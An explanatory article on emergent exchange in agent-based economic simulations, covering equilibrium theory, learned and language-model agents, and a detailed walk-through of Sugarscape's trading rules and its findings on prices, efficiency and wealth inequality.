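# Emergent exchange in simulated economies, from Sugarscape to the AI Economist

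## What is a simulated economy, and what would it mean for exchange to emerge in one?

A simulated economy is a computer program that keeps track of a population of agents, the goods each one holds, and what happens when the agents gather, use up or exchange those goods. An agent is a simulated individual with its own goods, needs and way of choosing what to do. Since about 1990, economists and computer scientists have built such programs to study the old question of whether prices and a division of labour can arise from many separate dealings with nobody in charge.

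These programs are agent-based models, which compute what a population does from the actions of its individual agents. The economist Leigh Tesfatsion (2002), in *Agent-Based Computational Economics*, compares the method to growing a culture in a laboratory dish. The modeller sets up the agents and their world and then does not intervene, so everything afterwards must come from the agents' interactions. In particular, the modeller may not calculate the right price separately and impose it.

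### Two agents and two goods

The smallest economy with trade has two agents and two goods. Suppose agent A holds 2 apples and 8 bananas, and agent B holds 8 apples and 2 bananas. Economists describe what an agent needs with a utility function, a formula that turns a bundle of goods into a single score. One simple formula multiplies the two quantities, so a bundle with no apples scores zero however many bananas are in it. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) surveys early models and reports that several use this formula. Under it, A and B both start with a score of 16.

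Now A gives B one banana for one apple. A has 3 apples and 7 bananas, B has the reverse, and both score 21. A second swap raises both scores to 24, and a third raises them to 25. A fourth would lower them to 24, so the agents stop trading. The world still has ten apples and ten bananas, so the improvement, which economists call the gains from trade, comes entirely from moving each fruit to the agent that has less of it.

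Trade here depends on each agent's marginal rate of substitution (MRS), which is how much of one good it would give up for one more unit of another. With the multiplying formula, a small gain in apples raises the score in proportion to the bananas held, and a small loss of bananas lowers it in proportion to the apples held. The two cancel when the agent gives up (bananas held ÷ apples held) bananas per apple, so that ratio is its MRS. At first, A would trade as many as 4 bananas for an apple, and B would accept as little as a quarter of a banana for one. For small trades, any rate between those two leaves both better off. Trade ends when the two MRSs are equal, which happens when each agent holds five of each fruit and both MRSs are 1. Macmillan's *Efficiency in Markets*, a textbook chapter, applies the same reasoning to cereal and pancakes, and trade there also ends when the MRSs are equal.

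A range of acceptable rates does not determine a price, and the rate chosen within it affects how much each agent gains. If the first swap had been two bananas for one apple, A would have gone to 18 and B to 28. A second swap, at one for one, would have brought them to 20 and 30, after which no exchange of whole fruit could help either agent without hurting the other. Both would have gained, but B would have received most of the total gain.

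### The auctioneer who is not there

The standard device for setting prices in economic theory is the Walrasian auctioneer, named after the nineteenth-century French economist Léon Walras. The auctioneer calls out prices, and everyone reports what they would buy and sell at them. The auctioneer raises the price of any good that is short and lowers the price of any good in surplus. Nobody trades until the total amount people want to buy of each good matches the total amount people want to sell.

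Under the multiplying formula, each of the two fruit-holders wants to hold equal values of both fruits. Suppose the auctioneer calls a price of two bananas per apple. A's holdings are then worth 12 bananas, so A wants 3 apples. B's are worth 18, so B wants 4.5. Together they want 7.5 of the ten apples, so the price is too high. At half a banana per apple they want 15, so the price is too low. At one banana per apple each wants five. This is the equilibrium price, at which the total quantity offered equals the total quantity wanted.

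The result is also Pareto-efficient, meaning nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. The first welfare theorem generalises this to any competitive equilibrium. Everyone faces the same price and trades until their MRS equals it, so all the MRSs match and no deal remains that both sides would accept. David Autor's *General equilibrium in a pure exchange economy* (2025), written for MIT students, lists the theorem's conditions: no side effects on third parties, perfect competition, no costs of trading, and full information. Simulated economies tend to break several of these by design. For example, agents may see only their neighbours, or lose time walking to a buyer. The theorem is best taken as a benchmark for such models, since it doesn't guarantee where they will end up.

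An efficient allocation is not necessarily fair. Autor points out that giving everything to one person is also Pareto-efficient. Modellers therefore report inequality separately, usually as a Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when all have the same to 1 when one agent has everything. The Gini is the average gap between pairs of people, divided by twice the mean. CORE Econ's *Measuring economic inequality* calculates it for incomes of 12, 4 and 2. The gaps are 10, 8 and 2, which average 6.67, and the mean income is 6, so the Gini is 0.56. One weakness of the Gini is that it can change only modestly while the share of the richest 1% changes a great deal, as Our World in Data's *Measuring inequality* (2023) illustrates with national figures.

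The auctioneer who sets prices in the standard model is neither a consumer nor a firm in the economy, as Tesfatsion (2005) stresses in *Agent-Based Computational Modeling and Macroeconomics*. A modeller who removes the auctioneer must specify who meets whom, what each party knows and who proposes the terms. Gintis (2012), in *The Dynamics of Pure Market Exchange*, goes further and argues that away from equilibrium there is no market price, only the private estimates that each trader has formed from past deals. We should then expect price dispersion, meaning that agents pay different prices for the same good at about the same time. Axtell (2005), in *The Complexity of Exchange*, lists price dispersion as a feature of decentralised trade in small, temporary groups, along with a change in who ends up with the wealth. The earlier swap of two bananas for one apple was a small example of both.

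### How the agents choose what to do

An agent can be written as a function from a situation to an action, as in *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026). Successive generations of models differ mostly in where that function comes from.

In the older models, the modeller writes the agents' decision rules by hand. A hand-coded (or rule-based) agent might follow the rule "if a neighbour's marginal rate of substitution differs from mine, swap at a rate halfway between them". Such rules are crude, partly so that the modeller can trace a surprising result in the population back to a few lines of code.

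A learned agent gets its behaviour from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each moment the agent receives an observation, such as a picture of its surroundings and a count of its fruit. It picks an action, such as a step to the left or an offer to trade. It then receives a reward, a number that might be positive for eating and negative for going hungry. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation, and in recent work it is a neural network that starts with random settings. Over many rounds of play, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The quantity to maximise is usually the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for a little less. The designer chooses what the agent can see, what it can do and what earns reward, and training determines the policy.

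This makes trade a much harder problem than it looks in a textbook. Johanson and colleagues take two farmers, Alice with corn and Bob with chickens, and list what the usual analysis takes for granted. Alice has to know that chickens would benefit her, that Bob has some, that Bob wants corn, and that some sequence of actions would exchange one for the other. Bob has to know all this too. A learned agent starts with none of this knowledge, not even that the other moving shapes are pursuing goals. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that has already happened, and the chance of producing a particular sequence at random shrinks exponentially with its length. With ten possible actions, a random agent produces a given six-step sequence about once in a million attempts, and a trade also needs a partner who happens to perform the other half.

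Language-model agents have almost the opposite problem. A large language model reads a text description of the agent's situation and picks its action. *Economic World Model* (2026) lists the inputs to that decision as a profile, a memory and the surrounding text. The model was trained on a great deal of human writing about buying, selling and haggling, so it does not need to discover what a trade is. A trade it proposes is therefore weaker evidence that trade arose from conditions inside the simulation.

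### Four things that can emerge

Here, a pattern is emergent when it is stable across the population and no single rule specifies it. "Exchange emerged" can refer to at least four different things, and if a model hard-codes one of them, another can still emerge.

The most basic thing that could emerge is trade itself. In a hand-coded economy it usually cannot emerge, because the modeller has programmed the agents to trade. Agents that learn their behaviour may or may not begin to trade.

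A common price may emerge even when trading itself is programmed. In a model Peter Albin and Duncan Foley published in 1992, traders sit in a circle, and nearby traders who want different goods swap at the midpoint of their marginal rates of substitution (MRSs). The code specifies both the trading and the formula for each deal. But the MRSs depend on who has already traded with whom, so whether exchange rates converge around the circle depends on the whole population, and one has to run the program to find out.

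Specialisation means that agents do different kinds of work and obtain the rest of what they need by exchange. How strong a finding it is depends on the starting conditions. If the designer makes one agent three times as good at picking apples and it ends up picking apples, it has responded to an incentive the designer built in. That is still a finding, particularly if the agent learned its behaviour, but it is a weaker one than if identical agents came to do different kinds of work.

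The last kind of emergence is that of institutions, such as money, marketplaces and shared rules of dealing. Gintis isolates this kind in a toy model where nobody buys anything. Each of 100 agents accepts one of ten goods as money, and in every period one agent, picked at random, switches to the good that another random agent accepts. The system has over four trillion possible states, but eventually everyone accepts the same good, and after that nothing changes. A good that 30 agents accept at the start has a 30% chance of becoming the common money.

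Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, apply the general worry to language-model agents. If the designer assigns the roles of buyer and seller, or supplies a ready-made market, the agents may only be acting out the scenario they were given. Zhang and Shang accept that work, scarcity and some means of transfer have to exist before agents can use them, but they want evidence beyond what the agents say. They count a loan only if the records show that a balance changed. This test seems worth applying to hand-coded and learned agents too.

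Growing a pattern in a simulation may not explain its counterpart in the real world. Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, is known for the motto "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence", but he denies that growing a pattern is enough to explain it. His example is a computer-drawn fern that looks very like a black spleenwort but assembles itself tip first, then some outer leaves, then a piece of root, which is not how a real fern grows. Rules that produce the right pattern are a candidate explanation, and different rules may produce it equally well.

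### Questions to ask of any model

Johanson and colleagues list ten design choices, each of which is a spectrum. One can go through them to find out what a model's designer decided and what the designer left to the agents.

- Production: do agents decide what to produce and how much, or do they simply start with a stock of goods?
- Consumption: do they choose when to use a good up, and can they save it or sell it on, or does the program consume everything at the end?
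- Prices: do agents propose their own terms, or does a formula or a central calculation set them?
- Partners: do agents seek each other out and deal directly, or does the program pair them? One common arrangement is a double auction, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and matching offers trade. The list of standing bids and asks is the order book.
- Quantities: can an agent hold some goods back for a better price, or must it sell all it has?
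- Space: do agents move around a map, sit at fixed points, or all share one place?
- Time: is a run one decision, a few set rounds, or thousands of small steps?
- Observation: do agents see everything, a handful of relevant numbers, or only a raw picture of what is near them?
- Prior knowledge: do they know the formula for their own utility, or must they find out what is good for them by trying it?
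- Agent quality: do they follow fixed rules, tune a few settings, or learn their whole behaviour from experience?

Any part of the outcome that the designer fixed in advance did not emerge. But a model need not leave everything open. As Johanson and colleagues note, someone who wants to know how a trading network affects prices has no use for agents that need long, compute-intensive training before they can trade at all. Their own learned agents also have the help of a mechanism that swaps the goods in one step once two offers match.

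Albin and Foley's circle of traders appeared in 1992, Gode and Sunder's markets of random bidders in 1993, and Sugarscape, Epstein and Axtell's landscape of foraging agents, in 1996. Wilhite's trading networks followed in 2001, Tesfatsion's ACE Trading World of firms and consumers in 2006, and Venkat and Wakeland's grid of traders in 2010. The AI Economist (2020, with a journal version in 2022) and Fruit Market (2022) used agents whose behavior was learned. EconAgent (2024) put language-model agents into an economy that, according to *Shachi* (2025), builds on the AI Economist's framework. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) ran 100 agents for 26 simulated weeks, and Zhang and Shang presented six-agent worlds the same year.

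## How do agents in Sugarscape harvest, eat and trade?

Sugarscape is a simulated landscape on which agents gather two foods, sugar and spice, and trade them with their neighbours. Joshua Epstein, a social scientist, and Robert Axtell, a computer modeller, built it at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. According to Peterson (1996), in *The Gods of Sugarscape*, the work was part of Project 2050, a joint venture with the Santa Fe Institute and the World Resources Institute on the conditions for sustainable development. In *Growing Artificial Societies*, Epstein and Axtell (1996) describe the model as a laboratory for finding which rules of individual behaviour are enough to produce a given social pattern. One such pattern, for Epstein, is a price that stabilises in a decentralised market.

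Modellers can switch on Sugarscape's rules for reproduction, inheritance, combat, disease, lending and pollution as an experiment requires. The basic trading economy needs only three rules: G (food grows back), M (agents move and harvest) and T (agents trade).

### The land and the agents

The standard landscape is a grid of 50 by 50 sites. Opposite edges join, so an agent that walks off the right side reappears on the left. Each site has a fixed capacity for sugar, a whole number from 0 to 4, and a current amount that cannot exceed it. *Sugarscape* (Isaac, 2024) describes two peaks of capacity 4 with a valley between them and bare sites around them.

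Spice has its own two hills. In the version that the Centre for Interdisciplinary Science's *Complex Systems-Sugarscape* documents, the spice map mirrors the sugar map, with sugar hills in the top right and bottom left and spice hills in the top left and bottom right. An agent on one hill therefore has plenty of one food within reach and little of the other.

Under rule G, each site regains α units per time step until it is full:

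new amount = min(old amount + α, capacity)

α is usually 1, so a site at the top of a hill takes four steps to recover from a harvest. This slow regrowth keeps the agents moving. When α is 4, every site refills in one step, and the Centre for Interdisciplinary Science reports that agents then settle on the edge of a terrace unless they can see a richer one.

Every agent has a metabolism for each food, which is the amount it uses up per step, and a vision, which is the number of sites it can see in each direction. The program draws these numbers at random when it creates the agent, and they stay fixed for life. In the sugar-only model, Isaac gives metabolisms from 1 to 4, visions from 1 to 6 and starting stocks from 5 to 25. Agents see only north, south, east and west, so even one with a vision of 6 sees just 24 other sites, about 1% of the landscape.

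When sugar is the only resource, an agent with a metabolism of 1 can survive indefinitely on a single site, because the site grows back exactly what the agent eats. An agent with a metabolism of 4 eats as much as four sites grow back, so it has to keep finding fresh ones. Agents store whatever they harvest beyond their needs, with no upper limit.

In the two-food economy, an agent dies as soon as it runs out of either sugar or spice, however much it has of the other. Some experiments add death from old age, but in the simplest trading runs an agent lives as long as its food lasts.

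### What counts as better off

To compare one pile of food with another, agents need a utility function, which Epstein and Axtell call a welfare function. Let w₁ and w₂ be the agent's stores of sugar and spice, let m₁ and m₂ be its metabolisms for them, and let M be the sum m₁ + m₂ (the letter has nothing to do with the name of rule M). Welfare is then

W = w₁^(m₁/M) · w₂^(m₂/M)

The two exponents add up to 1, and the food the agent burns faster has the larger one. An agent that needs one unit of sugar and three of spice per step has exponents of 1/4 and 3/4, so a 10% rise in its spice raises its welfare about three times as much as a 10% rise in its sugar. If either store is empty, welfare is zero, which matches the rule that an agent dies when it runs out of either food. When the two metabolisms are equal, W is the square root of w₁ × w₂, which ranks bundles in the same order as the multiplying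 formula for apples and bananas in the previous section.

The agent's marginal rate of substitution (MRS), in units of spice per unit of sugar, is again a ratio of its two stores, except that the formula first divides each store by the metabolism for that food:

MRS = (w₂/m₂) / (w₁/m₁)

The top of this fraction is the number of steps the agent's spice will last, and the bottom is the number of steps its sugar will last. If an agent has 20 spice and 10 sugar, and burns four spice and one sugar per step, its spice will last five steps and its sugar ten. Its MRS is therefore 0.5, so it would give up only half a unit of spice for a unit of sugar, even though it has more spice than sugar. An MRS above 1 means that sugar will run out first, and an MRS below 1 means that spice will.

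### Rule M: moving and harvesting

Agents act one at a time, in a random order. Kehoe (2015), in *The Specification of Sugarscape*, which restates the whole model in formal notation, quotes the book's wording of the movement rule. Its steps are these:

1. The agent looks as far as its vision permits in each of the four directions.
2. Among the unoccupied sites, it finds the one that would give it the highest welfare. If several are equally good, it takes the nearest.
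3. It moves to that site in a single jump.
4. It collects all the food there.

When sugar is the only food, the best site is the one with the most sugar, but once spice is added, the best site depends on what the agent already holds. Suppose agent A burns one unit of each food per step and holds 5 sugar and 20 spice. Its welfare is √(5 × 20) = 10. A site with 4 spice would raise that to √(5 × 24) ≈ 10.95, and a site with 1 sugar would raise it by the same amount, to √(6 × 20). A is therefore indifferent between the two sites, as its marginal rate of substitution (MRS) of 4 implies, and prefers a site with 2 sugar to either.

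The rule involves no planning. An agent does not remember where the spice hills were, and it cannot set out for one beyond its vision. The Centre for Interdisciplinary Science notes that, without trade, some agents with good vision and balanced needs travel from peak to peak, filling up on whichever food they lack. Agents with poor vision may pile up one food on their hill and starve because they lack the other. Trade gives them another way to get it.

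### Rule T: trading with a neighbour

After moving, an agent may trade with the agents on the four sites that touch its own. Tesfatsion's review of the book traces the incentive to trade to the randomly drawn metabolisms, which give agents different needs. Different harvests have the same effect, because two agents with identical needs will value sugar differently if one of them has been living on a sugar hill. For each pair, rule T works as follows:

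1. Both agents compute their MRSs. If these are equal, the pair does not trade.
2. The agent with the higher MRS buys sugar and pays in spice.
3. The price p, in units of spice per unit of sugar, is the geometric mean of the two MRSs: p = √(MRS of A × MRS of B).
4. If p is above 1, the buyer pays p units of spice for one unit of sugar. If p is below 1, one unit of spice buys 1/p units of sugar.
5. The trade goes ahead only if it raises the welfare of both agents and does not make their MRSs cross over, meaning that the agent with the higher MRS before the trade must not have the lower one after it. If the trade passes both tests, the pair starts again from step 1 with its new holdings. Otherwise it stops.

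The geometric mean sets a price that differs from both agents' valuations by the same ratio. If one agent values sugar at 4 spice and the other at 1, the price is 2, which is half the higher value and twice the lower one. The choice of units also doesn't affect the price. In sugar per spice, the valuations are 1/4 and 1, and their geometric mean is 1/2, which is equivalent to 2 spice per sugar. The ordinary average gives 2.5 spice per sugar when calculated in spice per sugar, but 1.6 when calculated in sugar per spice and converted back.

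Under step 4, each trade moves one unit of whichever food is more expensive at that price, and a whole unit can be too large for a mutually beneficial trade to go through. Suppose one agent holds 10 sugar and 11.5 spice, the other holds the reverse, and both burn one unit of each per step. The price is 1, and a one-for-one swap would raise each agent's welfare slightly, from 10.72 to 10.75. But the agent that began with the higher MRS would end with the lower one, so the crossover test blocks a trade that the welfare test would have allowed.

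### A worked trade

Suppose agent A, which has 5 sugar and 20 spice, moves next to agent B, which has 20 of each. Both burn one unit of each food per step, so each agent's marginal rate of substitution (MRS) is its spice divided by its sugar, which is 4 for A and 1 for B. A therefore trades spice for B's sugar, one unit of sugar at a time.

| Trade | Price (spice per sugar) | A's sugar and spice | B's sugar and spice | MRS of A and B | Welfare of A and B |
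|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 5 and 20 | 20 and 20 | 4.00 and 1.00 | 10.00 and 20.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 6 and 18 | 19 and 22 | 3.00 and 1.16 | 10.39 and 20.45 |
| 2 | 1.86 | 7 and 16.14 | 18 and 23.86 | 2.31 and 1.33 | 10.63 and 20.73 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 8 and 14.39 | 17 and 25.61 | 1.80 and 1.51 | 10.73 and 20.87 |
| 4 (rejected) | 1.65 | 9 and 12.74 | 16 and 27.26 | 1.42 and 1.70 | 10.71 and 20.88 |

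The price falls from one trade to the next because each purchase leaves A with more sugar and less spice. A fourth trade would put A's MRS below B's and lower A's welfare from 10.73 to 10.71. It would fail both tests, so the pair stops trading.

The two MRSs are 1.80 and 1.51 at that point, so the agents could still gain from trade. Exchanging a quarter of a unit of sugar at the fourth price would have helped both of them, but the rule does not allow a trade that small.

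The terms also differ from those an auctioneer would have reached. These two agents hold 40 spice and 25 sugar between them and need both foods equally, so if they were the whole market, supply would equal demand at a price of 1.6 spice per sugar. At that price, A would have bought 3.75 sugar and ended with a welfare of 11.07, and B would have ended with 20.55. Under rule T, A pays an average of 1.87 spice for each of three units and ends with 10.73, while B ends with 20.87. Both gain from trading, but A gains less and B more than at the auctioneer's price, because A's shortage of sugar pushes up the price of its first purchases.

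Small details of the program can change such a trade considerably. *Sugarscape Constant Growback Model with Traders*, a version written for the Python toolkit Mesa, rounds the quantities down to whole units, so A and B would trade only once. The second price, 1.86, would round down to one unit of spice, and B, whose MRS by then is 1.16, would lose by selling at that rate.

### What Epstein and Axtell coded, and what they left open

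Much of the trading behavior is coded in from the start. The agents do not have to discover that trade is possible or that sugar and spice keep them alive, since every agent has the correct welfare function. The program computes the price from both agents' true MRSs, so A cannot pretend to have plenty of sugar, and B cannot hold out for 3 spice when it sees how badly A needs to buy. Agents also cannot turn down a beneficial deal in the hope of a better one with another neighbor.

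*Replacing Sugarscape* (Kremer-Herman and Gupta, 2023), a recent reimplementation, describes trading in the original model as always fair, meaning that no agent can profit from it. This is right in that neither side can bargain for an advantage, but the worked example shows that one side can still get a better deal than it would at the equilibrium price. In terms of the four kinds of emergence in the previous section, trade itself does not emerge in Sugarscape, because rule T supplies it.

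Agents in Sugarscape move to where the food is and trade only with neighbors they find there. Epstein and Axtell did not program a marketplace or have agents search for trading partners. If 200 agents were placed at random on the 2,500 sites, an agent would have a neighbor only about 28% of the time. The hills of food bring agents together, but mostly with others harvesting the same food.

Which agents survive depends partly on when they trade. In Mesa's version, each agent moves, harvests and eats. Before trading begins, the program removes any agent that has run out of either food. A trade can therefore save an agent only if it happens in an earlier step than the one in which the agent would starve.

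No rule sets a price for the whole landscape, or even for one agent over time. Suppose that after trading with B, A trades with an agent C whose MRS is 0.5. A's MRS is now 1.80, so the new price is about 0.95 spice per sugar, little more than half of what A has just paid B. If A had met C first, its first unit of sugar would have cost 1.41 spice instead of 2, and it would then have met B with different holdings and got a different price there too. Over a run, hundreds of agents trade in an order that depends on where each last found food. Epstein and Axtell report that the average price nevertheless settles close to its equilibrium value when agents live indefinitely and their preferences stay fixed.

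## What did Sugarscape find about prices, welfare and inequality?

Chapter IV of *Growing Artificial Societies* reports that the average price settles when agents live indefinitely and keep the same tastes, but drifts when they die of old age or pick up new tastes from their neighbours. The first kind of agent is the closest Sugarscape comes to the traders of an economics textbook, but even these agents trade less than they profitably could.

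### A price close to equilibrium

No agent knows the equilibrium price, but the modellers can calculate it because the program stores every agent's holdings and welfare function. They add up what the agents would buy and sell at each possible price to get demand and supply curves, which cross at the equilibrium price.

Sugarscape's welfare function also allows a shortcut. Let a be the exponent on sugar, which is the agent's sugar metabolism divided by the sum of its two metabolisms. At any price, an agent wants sugar to make up a fraction a of the value of its holdings. If all agents have the same a, supply equals demand when

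price = a/(1 − a) × (total spice ÷ total sugar)

If agents need both foods equally, a is 1/2 and the price of sugar is total spice divided by total sugar. On a landscape whose spice hills mirror its sugar hills, the two totals should be about the same, so one unit of sugar should trade for about one unit of spice.

That is roughly what happens in the Centre for Interdisciplinary Science's version, where metabolisms vary across agents. In the first few steps, prices vary widely and agents trade heavily to swap their starting stocks for ones that suit their needs. Trade then drops to a steady level and prices settle near 1. If the average agent burns more sugar than spice, the price settles above 1, and slowing the regrowth of either food raises its price. No rule refers to how scarce a food is across the whole landscape, so the price's response to scarcity is emergent.

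Epstein and Axtell ask on page 108 whether agents can produce anything like an equilibrium price through local trade alone, and answer that in a definite sense they can. Two processes help explain how. Each trade brings the two parties' marginal rates of substitution (MRSs) closer together, and since the agents keep moving, each carries its new MRS to its next neighbours. Agents that live indefinitely can also build up large stocks, so that each harvest changes their valuations less. If an agent that needs both foods equally holds 10 units of each and harvests 4 sugar, its MRS falls from 1 to 0.71. If it holds 200 of each, the same harvest lowers its MRS only to 0.98.

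Prices never quite converge to a single price. Following Duncan Foley, Epstein and Axtell describe the equilibrium as statistical (p. 114), meaning that individual trades continue at different prices while the overall distribution of prices stays about the same. In a 1994 passage they quote (p. 113), Foley revises the first welfare theorem to say that a market in statistical equilibrium comes close to a Pareto-efficient allocation without reaching one, and that price dispersion measures how close it comes.

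Dispersion is a reasonable measure because rule T always sets a price between the two parties' MRSs. If one pair trades sugar at 1 spice and another pair elsewhere trades it at 2, the buyer who paid 2 and the seller who accepted 1 would both have done better by trading with each other.

### Gains that the agents leave unused

Epstein and Axtell find that the agents in their runs trade less than they would at the equilibrium price. Agents can deal only with their neighbours, so some demand always goes unmet (p. 114). They conclude that exchanges which are nearly Pareto-optimal locally add up to a market that is far from optimal globally (p. 116).

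A small example shows how both can be true. Two neighbours on a sugar hill each hold 20 sugar and 10 spice. Two neighbours on a spice hill each hold 10 sugar and 20 spice. All four need both foods equally. Both MRSs are 0.5 on the sugar hill and 2 on the spice hill, so neither pair has a reason to trade. If each sugar-hill agent could swap five sugar for five spice with an agent from the spice hill, all four would hold 15 of each food, and each agent's welfare would rise from 14.1 to 15.

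Starr and Goldman (1982), in *Pairwise, t-Wise, and Pareto Optimalities*, call an allocation pairwise optimal if no two traders can find a swap that helps one of them without hurting the other. Sugarscape's rule requires something weaker, since it applies only to pairs of neighbours. With just two goods, and everyone holding some of each, the allocation would become fully efficient if every pair could meet and trade in small enough amounts, because all the MRSs would end up equal. Sugarscape therefore loses efficiency mainly because of limits on which traders meet, and to a lesser extent because trades move a whole unit at a time.

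The size of the loss is harder to judge, because a shortfall in trade volume can be a poor guide to the shortfall in welfare. In the previous section's worked trade, agent A bought three units of sugar from B, when it would have bought 3.75 at the auctioneer's price. Volume was 20% too low, but the two agents together obtained 98% of the possible welfare gain, because the last units traded add the least welfare. The four agents on separate hills obtained none of their possible gain. How much a whole Sugarscape market loses depends on which of these situations is more common.

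### Old age, changing tastes and pollution

The next experiments, which begin on page 120, make the agents mortal. When an agent dies, a new one with random characteristics replaces it. Epstein and Axtell report that this widens the spread of prices.

Newcomers bring unbalanced holdings. Under the replacement rule that Kehoe restates for the sugar-only model, a new agent starts with 5 to 25 units of sugar. If the same range applies to spice, and metabolisms run from 1 to 4, a newcomer might hold 5 sugar and 25 spice while burning 4 sugar and 1 spice per step. Its MRS is then 20. A newcomer with the reverse holdings and metabolisms has an MRS of 0.05. When the newcomer with an MRS of 20 meets an established agent whose MRS is 1, rule T sets a price of 4.47 spice per sugar, even if the market around them has settled. If agents live for 60 to 100 steps, as in the Centre for Interdisciplinary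 Science's runs with reproduction, a population of 130 gains one or two newcomers at every step. Each death also removes an agent that may have traded for decades and built up a large, well-balanced stock.

Changing tastes affect the equilibrium price itself. Agents in Sugarscape carry cultural attributes, typically eleven, each with two possible values. As Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1995) describe in *Aligning Simulation Models*, an active agent picks an attribute at random for each neighbour, and a neighbour that differs on it switches to match. In the experiments with changing tastes, an agent's culture affects how much it values each food. Suppose that imitation raises the typical exponent on sugar from 0.5 to 0.6. By the formula above, the equilibrium price rises by half, although the landscape holds as much food as before. If the exponent then drifts down to 0.4, the equilibrium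 price falls to less than half of its peak. Epstein and Axtell compare the path of the average price to a random walk, a series in which each change is unrelated to the last.

Prices can wander even in a market that works well. An auctioneer serving the same population would also have to raise the price of sugar when tastes moved towards it. The fair test is how far the actual price lies from the moving equilibrium price, and how widely prices are spread around it. Old age and changing tastes therefore seem to pose different problems. As agents die, new ones keep arriving with valuations far from everyone else's, while cultural change moves the price that trades would otherwise approach.

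In another experiment (pages 127 to 129), Epstein and Axtell disturb the market with pollution. Gathering and eating food produce pollution, which builds up on the site. In the earlier sugar-only runs, agents abandoned the most polluted peaks, and many returned once the pollution began to spread across the landscape. In the trading economy, a temporary burst of pollution pushes prices away from their statistical equilibrium, and they take about twice as long to return as they took to move away. One plausible reason is that agents use up their stocks of a food quickly when they flee its hills, but can rebuild them only a few units at a time.

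### More survivors, more inequality

On pages 111 and 112 of their book, Epstein and Axtell show that trade raises the landscape's carrying capacity, the number of agents it can support. Kremer-Herman and Gupta put the increase shown in the book for trade and lending together at 10% to 25%. The Centre for Interdisciplinary Science found about 115 agents without trade and 130 with it, a rise of 13%. With trade, the same food supply supports more agents because less food sits unused in the stores of agents about to starve for lack of the other kind.

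Trade can also decide whether a population survives. When the Centre added reproduction to the two-food economy without trade, about four populations in five crashed after one generation, and most of those soon died out. They crashed because all the founders started at age 0 and so grew old together. With trade, about four populations in five still came close to extinction, but then recovered and grew well beyond the original 500. Prices varied widely during the crisis because the few remaining agents seldom had neighbours to trade with. On page 160, Epstein and Axtell suggest that economic policy can therefore be a kind of population policy.

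Wealth in Sugarscape becomes unequal even without trade. In the sugar-only economy, the distribution of wealth starts out symmetrical but becomes highly skewed, with many poor agents and a few rich ones (page 33). MIT Technology Review reports that this skew appeared in run after run, under many variations of the rules and the environment. Rich agents tend to see far and eat little, and the very richest also started near a sugar peak and lived a long time. Income, an agent's harvest minus what it eats, is much less skewed than wealth, so a good part of the inequality comes from saving over time.

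Epstein and Axtell report that trade makes the distribution of wealth more unequal (p. 123), and they present this as a trade-off between equality and economic performance. Some of the rise in inequality may occur simply because trade keeps poor agents alive. For example, three agents with wealth of 10, 10 and 40 have a Gini coefficient of 0.50. If trade saves a fourth agent with wealth of 2, the Gini rises to 0.61, though nobody has become poorer. Comparing the same agents with and without trade would separate this effect from any tendency of trade to favour the rich.

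Trade also creates horizontal inequality, in which agents that start out equal end up unequal. Stevenson (2021) explains in *Population and Inequality Dynamics in Simple Economies* that the term comes from debates about taxation, where a tax is horizontally fair if it leaves equally well-off people equally well off. Foley had found the same kind of inequality in his statistical analysis of markets.

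In Sugarscape, identical agents can end up with unequal welfare because of the order in which agents meet. For example, twins might each hold 5 sugar and 20 spice and need both foods equally. The first meets an agent with 20 of each. By the previous section's calculation, it gets three sugar for an average of 1.87 spice each and ends with welfare of 10.73. The second meets an agent with 20 sugar and only 10 spice. This neighbour is keener to sell sugar, so the second twin gets five for an average of 1.33 spice each and ends with welfare of 11.56. The twins did not choose differently, and in the auctioneer's market, where everyone trades at one price, they would have ended up with identical bundles.

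Lending, which Epstein and Axtell add on pages 131 to 133, produces a further kind of inequality. In the Centre's version of the rule, an agent too poor to have children may borrow from a neighbour with sugar to spare and repays the loan with interest ten steps later. Agents divide into those that only lend, those that only borrow, and a middle tier that borrows from some neighbours and lends to others, in steady proportions. The rule sets the terms of each loan but doesn't assign any agent to the middle tier. When agents can also inherit wealth, fewer of them need loans and the lending tiers shrink.

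### What the results imply about free markets

Epstein and Axtell draw a political lesson from the price experiments. On page 95 they describe the usual case for leaving markets alone, which is that markets reach equilibrium prices and people who trade at those prices arrive at an efficient allocation. But if a market never reaches equilibrium, the first welfare theorem doesn't apply to it, and this argument is much weaker. On page 136 they suggest that regulation may have a role. Epstein was blunter with Peterson, telling him that the assumption that markets can produce efficient allocations on their own "is deeply challenged by our work".

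The page 95 argument seems right within its limits, since the theorem does not guarantee that traders will reach equilibrium. Sugarscape is a clear example, because its agents fail to reach equilibrium even though they always take beneficial deals, know their own needs perfectly and never cheat.

It doesn't follow that regulation would do better. In Epstein and Axtell's comparison of economies with and without trade, trade improved survival but not equality. To show that a market needs regulating, one would have to add a regulator, give it only the information a regulator could plausibly collect, and see whether the agents fared better. A price ceiling wouldn't help the four agents stuck on separate hills, who need a way to meet.

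Defenders of markets can also point to what Sugarscape leaves out, such as merchants. In the four-agent example, sugar is worth half a unit of spice on the sugar hill and two units on the spice hill, so a trader who carried sugar from one to the other could nearly quadruple their spice on each trip. In a real economy, a price gap this large attracts people who profit from it and narrow it by trading. Sugarscape's agents move some goods between hills as they forage, but rule T allows only deals that immediately raise an agent's own welfare, so no agent can buy food purely to resell it, and there are no firms to do so either.

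Sugarscape also has little or no production. Agents choose where to harvest, but they look for the food they need and never gather extra sugar to sell when its price is high. Much of the traditional case for free prices is that a high price leads producers to make more of a good. Sugarscape can't test this, because prices have no direct effect on where agents go.

The agents also have no memory of prices. The newcomer who pays 4.47 spice for its first sugar would refuse if it knew that sugar usually sells for about 1 and had enough left to reach another seller. The lack of money probably matters less here than in most economies, because with only two goods, any two agents who value them differently can barter directly, without having to search for a partner who both has what they want and wants what they have.

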